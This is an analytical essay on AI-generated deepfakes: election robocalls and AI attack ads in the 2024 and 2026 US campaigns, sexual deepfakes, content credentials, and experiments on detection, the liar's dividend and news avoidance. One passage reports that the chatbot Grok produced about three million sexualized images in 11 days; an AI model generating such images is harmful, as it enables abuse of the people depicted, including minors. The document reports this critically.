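Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, concluded that AI did not define the 2024 US campaign, although the public had wide access to the tools and many people had expected deepfakes to disrupt elections that year. In January, about 5,000 Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a robocall in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them to skip the state's primary. According to AARP's *8 Things to Know About Election Disinformation in the Age of AI*, a political operative tied to Biden's challenger Dean Phillips admitted creating the call, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the operative $6 million. The commission also banned AI voices in robocalls within days of the call.

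Two international counts from that year differ widely because they covered different sets of cases. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a body of scientists, recorded 215 instances of generative AI in elections around the world. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, then both at Princeton, reviewed 78 cases collected by the magazine *Wired*. They found that half involved no intent to deceive, as when a campaign uses AI to translate a candidate's speech. They also judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

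Neither total measures harm, because a count of instances gives a robocall to thousands of voters the same weight as an image that hardly anyone saw. The count also depends on which instances journalists and researchers happened to notice.

### The 2026 midterms

Two years later, American campaigns were buying AI ads on a large scale. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports at least 164 political ads generated or enhanced with AI as of September 4, with just under $80 million spent on them, up from 33 ads and about $20 million in May. The project's next count, reported in Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026), was 220 ads and $137 million through October 11. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total at $187 million, more than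 3,000 times the spending in 2024.

That ratio is imprecise because the 2024 figure is only $50,000, according to Shuham (2026) in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. One overlooked ad with a moderate budget could cut the ratio sharply. But spending clearly rose from almost nothing to a great deal.

The project's researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for signs of AI in the ads they already tracked. They call their total an undercount because nobody can be sure which ads used AI. They also counted ads that used AI whether or not they were deceptive. One Republican ad in New York, which is unlikely to have fooled anyone, showed the Tooth Fairy complaining that she could no longer afford her job under Governor Kathy Hochul.

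Other ads were more realistic. In Georgia, a group allied with Senate Republicans ran an ad that showed Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments and did not disclose that it used AI. In a Pennsylvania ad, a synthetic Governor Josh Shapiro boasted of fast-tracking data centers after receiving $5 million in contributions, but also said that the ad was made with AI.

In September, 69% of the ads on the Wesleyan list had no disclaimer about AI, and these accounted for 78% of the spending. The real share is probably higher, because the researchers find ads partly by searching for disclaimers and so are more likely to miss ads without one. Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80% of the ads on the list, and pro-Democratic sponsors 11%. After the election, Deck put the share from Republican-affiliated groups at 90%.

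The best-known ad came from Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas. It showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with a crayon while saying that God was non-binary and had created six genders. Walker (2026) explains in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that the ad combined real remarks by Talarico about biological sex, God and Christianity, dropped some of their context and changed some of the words. This makes it harder to rebut than a pure invention, because Talarico could deny making the speech but not having said anything like it.

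Months before Paxton's ad, PolitiFact had reported on six AI ads mocking Talarico from a group called Citizens for Sanity. In one, a lifelike Talarico appears to announce that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist" while a woman hurries her children past.

Talarico responded to the fakes by criticizing Paxton in his own ads. Shuham describes one in which he walks among television sets playing the attacks and says he doesn't need AI, since "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough." Another ad carried the line "Made by humans, not AI." But the fakes also led him to spend part of his airtime telling voters that he was not a member of the Chinese Communist Party.

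These ads are some evidence against the view that professional norms will contain deepfakes. Habgood-Coote's argument is strongest for people who can be identified and have a reputation to lose. Paxton had a reputation to lose, and he still released a deepfake of his opponent under his own name.

### Did the ads work?

Talarico beat Paxton. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported for NPR that after heavy losses up and down the ballot, Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads. The title's claim that the ads didn't sway voters is stronger than election results can support. Without the ad, Paxton might have lost by more, or he might have won.

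Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, was also the target of a deepfake ad, and he lost his primary in May by 10 percentage points. The Washington Times (2026) remarked that the ad had "in part" done its job, but its reporter Seth McLaughlin called any direct link between the ad and the defeat "quite debatable". He was right to be careful, since more money was spent on advertising in that race than in any other House race in history. An election result alone, whether Massie's defeat or Talarico's victory, doesn't prove whether deepfakes work.

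Comparing many races would not isolate the effect of AI ads either. Republicans ran most of the ads and did badly in 2026, so comparing campaigns that used AI with those that didn't would largely mean comparing the two parties. A proper test would show an AI ad to some randomly chosen voters and not to others. An attack may work because of what it alleges rather than because it was made with AI, so a better test would also show a third group the same message made with actors or real footage.

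A synthetic attack ad could hurt either its target or the candidate who runs it. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker that seeing a public figure do something bad may leave negative emotions even in viewers who know it is synthetic. Kreps, who ran the experiment on legislators, thought that Paxton risked a backlash from voters who distrust AI and would have done better to rely on the real quotes alone. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* that consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by humans. This fits Kreps's advice, though people can dislike an attack ad and still remember the attack.

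### Sexual deepfakes

Ovadya focused on political scenarios and said little about sexual deepfakes, although Warzel's profile of him mentioned hobbyists who were already making them. In 2019 the security firm Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were nonconsensual pornography, mostly of female celebrities. Since then, apps that "undress" people in ordinary photographs have extended this abuse to people who aren't public figures.

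Many victims of deepfake nudes are children. In 2025 the child-protection organization Thorn published a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. One in eight said they knew someone who had been targeted with deepfake nudes, and one in 17 said it had happened to them. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. The group extrapolated from a sample and counted suggestive images as well as explicit ones.

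The harm from fake nudes doesn't depend on the later steps of Ovadya's argument. A classmate who shares one may know it is fake, and it still humiliates the girl it shows. Better ways of proving which images are genuine would therefore do little for her. She needs the image taken down, and the US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

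### What became of the remedies

Part of the authenticity infrastructure that Ovadya asked for now exists, mainly as content credentials. These are signed data attached to a file that record which device or program made it and any later edits. Leica sold the first camera with them in 2023, and Google added them to the Pixel 10 phone's camera in 2025.

Ovadya also wanted platforms and browsers to show this proof to viewers, but they have been slow to do so. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI video carrying content credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was synthetic, in a description few would read. A California law passed that month gives large platforms until January 2027 to start showing such data. Until most genuine footage carries credentials, a video without them could be real or fake, so a bystander filming on an older phone gains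 no protection against being accused of faking the footage.

His other proposals have had mixed results. The Wesleyan count is the kind of continuous monitoring he wanted, but it covers only political ads. Social media became harder to monitor in 2024, when Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to see what was spreading on Facebook. In 2025 Meta replaced the fact-checkers it paid in the United States with a system like X's Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a post once users who normally disagree rate the correction as helpful. This system rewards agreement across political divides, but it doesn't change how most posts are ranked.

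American legislators have mostly required disclosure of deepfakes in political ads rather than banning them. Tuquero counted sixteen states that passed laws on AI in elections around the 2024 campaign, and the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* put the number with laws covering political ads at more than 30 by June 2026. Solender counts four states that prohibit certain deepfakes in political ads and 27 more that require some form of disclosure. No federal law specifically regulates deepfakes in political ads. Georgia requires no disclosure, so the makers of the Ossoff ads did not have to say they had used AI. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican ad that allegedly lacked the required label, and the Republican candidate replied that it was satire.

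Ovadya had doubted that labels would be enough, and an ad from Michigan's Senate race shows why. It used AI to show the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The group behind the ad disclosed the use of AI in writing and aloud, and defended the ad as based on El-Sayed's own statements and documented reporting. A viewer who noticed the label would know that the game never took place, but would still have to find out whether the ad's accusation was fair.

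## Can people still tell what is real, and do they still care?

Ovadya's warning groups together three effects that fakes can have on people. People may believe the fakes, doubt real recordings, or give up trying to tell which is which. A society could suffer badly from one of these while the other two stayed rare, so each should be measured separately.

Researchers usually study belief and doubt by showing people a mixture of real and fake items and asking which are real. Discernment is the gap between how often people believe the real items and how often they believe the fakes. In a hypothetical example, people believe 80% of real clips and 50% of fakes, so discernment is 30 points. After a warning about deepfakes, they believe 65% of real clips and 35% of fakes. Discernment is still 30 points, so the warning has made people more suspicious but no better at telling real clips from fakes.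 Measuring only belief in fakes would make the warning look like a success, because it would miss the 15-point fall in belief in real clips.

Neither figure measures apathy, because people in an experiment have agreed to judge every clip, usually for money. Even someone who has given up on the news will answer. Evidence of apathy has to come from what people do outside experiments, such as whether they still read the news or check a claim before repeating it.

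### Believing fakes

People are poor at spotting deepfakes. In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled the results of 56 papers and found an average accuracy of about 56%, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on video was about 57%.

Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people respond to a single video in *Is Seeing Believing?* In the last of their three experiments, 365 American adults watched a seven-minute lecture on viruses by a presenter they didn't know. Some saw the original recording, and others saw a version with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Afterwards the researchers asked them whether the video had been digitally altered.

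Of those who saw the full deepfake, 54% said it was fake, 18% said it was genuine and 28% didn't know. Of those who saw the real recording, fewer than half said it was genuine, while 14% said it was fake and 39% didn't know.

The 54% is probably too high for 2026. Wegmann and colleagues ran this experiment in September 2023, with software that animated a portrait of only 256 by 256 pixels and an open-source voice model trained on 14 minutes of speech. These tools left flaws that viewers could notice, and newer generators leave fewer. The result for the real recording is less dated because it doesn't depend on the quality of any generator, but the question itself may have made some viewers suspicious.

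Viewers also found the deepfake's message nearly as credible as the original's, rating it 5.6 out of 7 against 6.2, and learned just as much from it. Their trust was justified, because every version gave the same facts about viruses. Recognizing that a video is synthetic is a separate task from judging whether its message is true, as the campaign ads with AI labels also showed.

*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* tested whether people notice deepfakes when, as in everyday viewing, nobody has asked them to look for alterations. About 33% of people who saw a deepfake among ordinary clips noticed anything odd, compared with 34% of people who saw only real clips.

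### Doubting real recordings

The first well-known experiment on political deepfakes found that they confused more people than they deceived. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of the warning video in which a synthetic Obama insults Trump. Only about 16% believed that Obama had said it. But more than a third of those who saw clips without the explanation of the trick were unsure, compared with 28% of those who saw the full video. The people who were unsure also trusted news on social media less.

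Two years later John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow reported two experiments on warning people about deepfakes. The warnings made people more likely to call any video fake, including real ones, and did not help them pick out manipulated political videos.

Doubt can therefore grow where there are few fakes. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of AI literacy training, notes that people encounter misinformation online less often than commonly assumed, while public concern about it is relatively high. A person may have seen dozens of warnings about political deepfakes without ever seeing one.

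Training can work better than a warning alone. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) recruited 1,200 Americans and gave most of them one of five short lessons on AI-generated images. Each person then judged five real images and ten fakes, some of which had gone viral. The table shows how often they judged each kind to be real.

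| Lesson | Real images judged real | Fake images judged real | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 39% | 45 points |
| Written tips on common errors | 83% | 31% | 52 points |
| The same tips with example images | 80% | 26% | 54 points |
| A game of finding the errors | 81% | 34% | 47 points |
| Practice with right-or-wrong feedback | 84% | 40% | 44 points |
| An explanation of how AI makes images | 84% | 36% | 48 points |

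The tips with examples worked best. They cut the share of fakes that fooled people by 13 points, but discernment rose by only 9, because people also believed fewer of the real images. Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not increase scepticism towards real images, but their test was inconclusive and cannot show this. The data are compatible with this lesson reducing belief in real images by up to 9 points.

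Even the gain was short-lived. Two weeks later, people who had seen the examples were only 5 points better at spotting fakes than those who had no lesson, a difference that could easily be chance. The tips may also go out of date quickly, since they rely on merged fingers and garbled text, which image generators now produce less often.

Participants said they would be less willing to share images they thought were fake than images they thought were real. They might behave differently in practice, but their answers suggest they still care what is real, because people who had become indifferent to the truth would have no reason to make the distinction.

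### When politicians cry "fake"

The liar's dividend depends on doubt that a politician can exploit. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Most participants read about a real scandal involving an American politician, while about 3,500 watched a video instead. Some then read a made-up response in which the politician called the story fake and either stressed that nobody can know what is true anymore or blamed political opponents to rally supporters.

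Both kinds of false denial were effective against written reports. In one of the experiments, described in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, 44% of people who had read about the scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with between 32% and 34% of those who also read the false denial. Attitudes softened even among members of the opposing party.

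Calling a story fake mostly failed when the scandal was on video. Blaming opponents did help to discredit a filmed scandal in one experiment, but Schiff and colleagues treat this as an exception. Politicians therefore gained most against newspaper stories, where deepfakes matter least, since anyone could call such a story false long before AI could imitate a voice. Calling a story fake also worked better than silence or an apology, but it was not clearly better than a plain denial, so some of the dividend probably comes from denying the story at all.

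Two other findings count against the wider warning. The false claims didn't generally lower trust in the media, and they raised support for politicians without consistently making people disbelieve the scandal. The second finding suggests some people wanted an excuse to forgive the politician more than they wanted to know what had happened, which fits Chesney and Citron's point about bias.

The video result is the most reassuring, but also the most likely to have changed. The paper appeared in February 2024, before software that makes realistic video from a written description was widely available. If viewers have since learned that any clip could be synthetic, a politician's denial may now work better. Researchers should repeat the video experiments with a 2026 audience.

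### Doubt in Sudan's war

Nearly all of this evidence comes from rich democracies, whereas Ovadya thought apathy was already common in places with poor information. Mohamed (2025) studied one such place, Sudan, in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*. Sudan's army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by the general known as Hemedti, since April 2023. AI fakes were still a small part of the war's disinformation, but accusations of AI fakery had become a separate problem.

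Mohamed compared the most-liked comments under two posts on X. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted an AI-generated recording of al-Burhan apparently ordering an attack on civilians. Of 106 comments, 82% expressed distrust of the post and 9% expressed trust. This is weak evidence that commenters detected the fake. The most common reason given was distrust of the presenter, at 37% of the reasons Mohamed coded, and only 10% mentioned AI. Some commenters accepted the fake recording as real and defended what the general seemed to say. They were right to distrust the post, but they did so because of their politics, and a fake that suited those politics might have persuaded them.

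In the other post, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol tried to exploit the liar's dividend by blaming AI for an embarrassing leaked recording that was in fact authentic. Of 105 comments, 91% rejected his claim and 2% accepted it. Many argued that AI could not yet produce three people talking over one another in local slang with inside jokes. That argument was sensible in 2023, but it gets weaker as the software improves.

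Early in the war, supporters of the army spread the rumour that Hemedti was dead and that any new footage of him was AI-generated. The Sudanese fact-checking organization Beam Reports later surveyed people about it. Among 378 who had seen a video of him from after his supposed death, 53% believed it was real and 47% distrusted it or were unsure. Many Sudanese wanted him dead, as a punishment or because they hoped it would end the war, and the possibility that footage was AI-generated gave them a reason to reject evidence that he was alive.

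The comments are a rough measure, because Mohamed's "distrusting" label covers doubts about a post's story as well as its recording, and people who comment on X are more political than those who just read. Still, the two cases suggest that a denial works when people already want to believe it. Ardol asked a hostile public to believe something that suited only him, whereas people already wished the rumour about Hemedti were true.

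### Cynicism and apathy

None of these people had stopped caring what was real, and the Sudanese commenters argued about it furiously. Mohamed's label for comments that treated a recording's authenticity as irrelevant can apply to at most 9% of the comments on the al-Burhan post and at most 4% of those on Ardol's, since other labels account for the rest. But people who no longer care what is true are unlikely to comment on it, so this method would miss the most apathetic.

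On reality apathy, Mohamed relies on *When seeing is not believing* (Liu, Wang and Luo, 2025), a study of AI-generated images in the news. By Mohamed's account, the study found that people with little confidence in their ability to deal with AI were more cynical. Reporterzy.info's article on the study, *Deepfake blurs truth and falsehood*, draws the hopeful conclusion that education and checking tools could help audiences regain control over what they take to be true. *The Role of Self-Efficacy and Intellectual Humility* (2025) links cynicism about the media to how many deepfakes people think they have seen.

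Cynicism is a poor measure of apathy, since people who believe that the media lie may spend hours looking for proof. The number of deepfakes people think they have seen is also an unreliable measure of exposure, because cynics tend to be quicker to call things deepfakes. A link between cynicism and reported exposure therefore may not mean that deepfakes cause cynicism.

Experts still expect checking to wear people down. Kreps told Walker that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought that the more artificial media people consume, the less they might care what is true. These are forecasts, and they need data on behaviour to support them.

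### Trust and news avoidance

The longest series of such data comes from the *Digital News Report*, an annual survey of people in dozens of countries by the Reuters Institute at Oxford. In 2017, 29% said they sometimes or often avoided the news. The figure reached 38% in early 2022 and 40% in 2025. Ovadya predicted roughly this behaviour, but most of the rise came before ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and before most people had seen a convincing deepfake or could make one.

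The reasons people give for avoiding the news don't fit Ovadya's explanation well either. In 2025, 39% of avoiders said the news had a bad effect on their mood, 31% felt worn out by the amount of it, and 30% thought there was too much coverage of war and conflict. Feeling worn out comes closest to reality apathy, but that answer was about the amount of news and doesn't show that people found it hard to tell what was real. More than a third of avoiders had also said in 2017, before the AI boom, that they couldn't rely on the news to be true.

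Trust in news has fluctuated more. The share of people who said they trusted most news most of the time was 44% in 2018, fell to 38% in 2020, returned to 44% in 2021 during the pandemic, and was 40% from 2023 to 2025. *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 1* (2026), a Reuters Institute podcast about the report's latest edition, says that trust has since slipped again and that interest in news is declining. The largest changes, the fall by 2020 and the rise in 2021, happened before generative AI was widely used.

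In the United States the decline is much older. Gallup found that 72% of Americans trusted the mass media a great deal or a fair amount in 1976. That share fell to 32% by 2016 and 28% by 2025, so nearly all of the decline came before Ovadya's first talk. In 2025, 51% of Democrats trusted the media, compared with 8% of Republicans. If people distrusted the news mainly because they could no longer tell real recordings from fakes, levels of trust should be more similar in the two parties. Politics explains the gap better, though AI may still be adding to a distrust that has other causes.

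### A quiz for newspaper readers

Unlike a survey, an experiment can isolate the effect of AI. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026), Campante, Durante and colleagues ran one with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers, 94% of them subscribers, took a short quiz. Half saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones were made by AI. The other half saw similar pictures and had to say which countries they were taken in.

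The AI quiz was meant to show readers how hard the task is. They got 28% of the answers right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four options. In the other quiz, readers got 88% right.

After the AI quiz, readers were more worried about disinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. They also trusted the news very slightly less. Average trust in the *Süddeutsche* itself fell from about 2.91 to 2.89 on a scale that ends at 3, and trust across all outlets fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The earlier working paper, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), had reported a drop of 0.1 standard deviations across all outlets.

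After discovering that they couldn't tell real from fake, these readers visited the paper's site about 2.5% more often over the next three days than readers who took the other quiz. If the discovery made people give up, they should have visited less. The difference in visits faded within a couple of weeks, but after five months about 1.1 percentage points more of them still had a subscription, which means that roughly a third fewer had cancelled.

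Campante and colleagues' explanation is that AI makes every source less reliable, but a newspaper that checks its pictures loses less reliability than a social media feed does. Readers can therefore trust the newspaper a little less than before and still need it more. The same reasoning applies to the example of the ministers and bribes.

This is the best evidence against reality apathy so far, because it is based on what people did over several months. But those people were already paying for a good newspaper. The heaviest readers accounted for the extra visits, while the lightest readers did not change their habits. People without a trusted source might respond quite differently, and Ovadya's argument is mostly about them. Three pairs of pictures are also very little exposure compared with years of fakes in a feed. The researchers ran another survey in February 2026 and found no remaining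 effect on worry or trust.

Readers without such loyalty may not notice that an image is AI-generated. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870 British adults saw the same article with either a news agency photo or a similar AI image. On average, the AI image made little difference to how many wanted the outlet's newsletter. Participants were also bad at remembering where the picture had come from. Demand may have held steady because they trusted the outlet anyway, or because they never thought about whether the picture was real.

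A direct test of reality apathy would have to separate those possibilities. Researchers could show people a doubtful clip, offer them a way to check it that takes a minute, and record how many use it. Repeating this every year, in countries with many fakes and countries with few, would show whether people check less as fakes multiply. Researchers would also need to ask those who don't check why, because people who trust the source and people who have given up would both skip the check.
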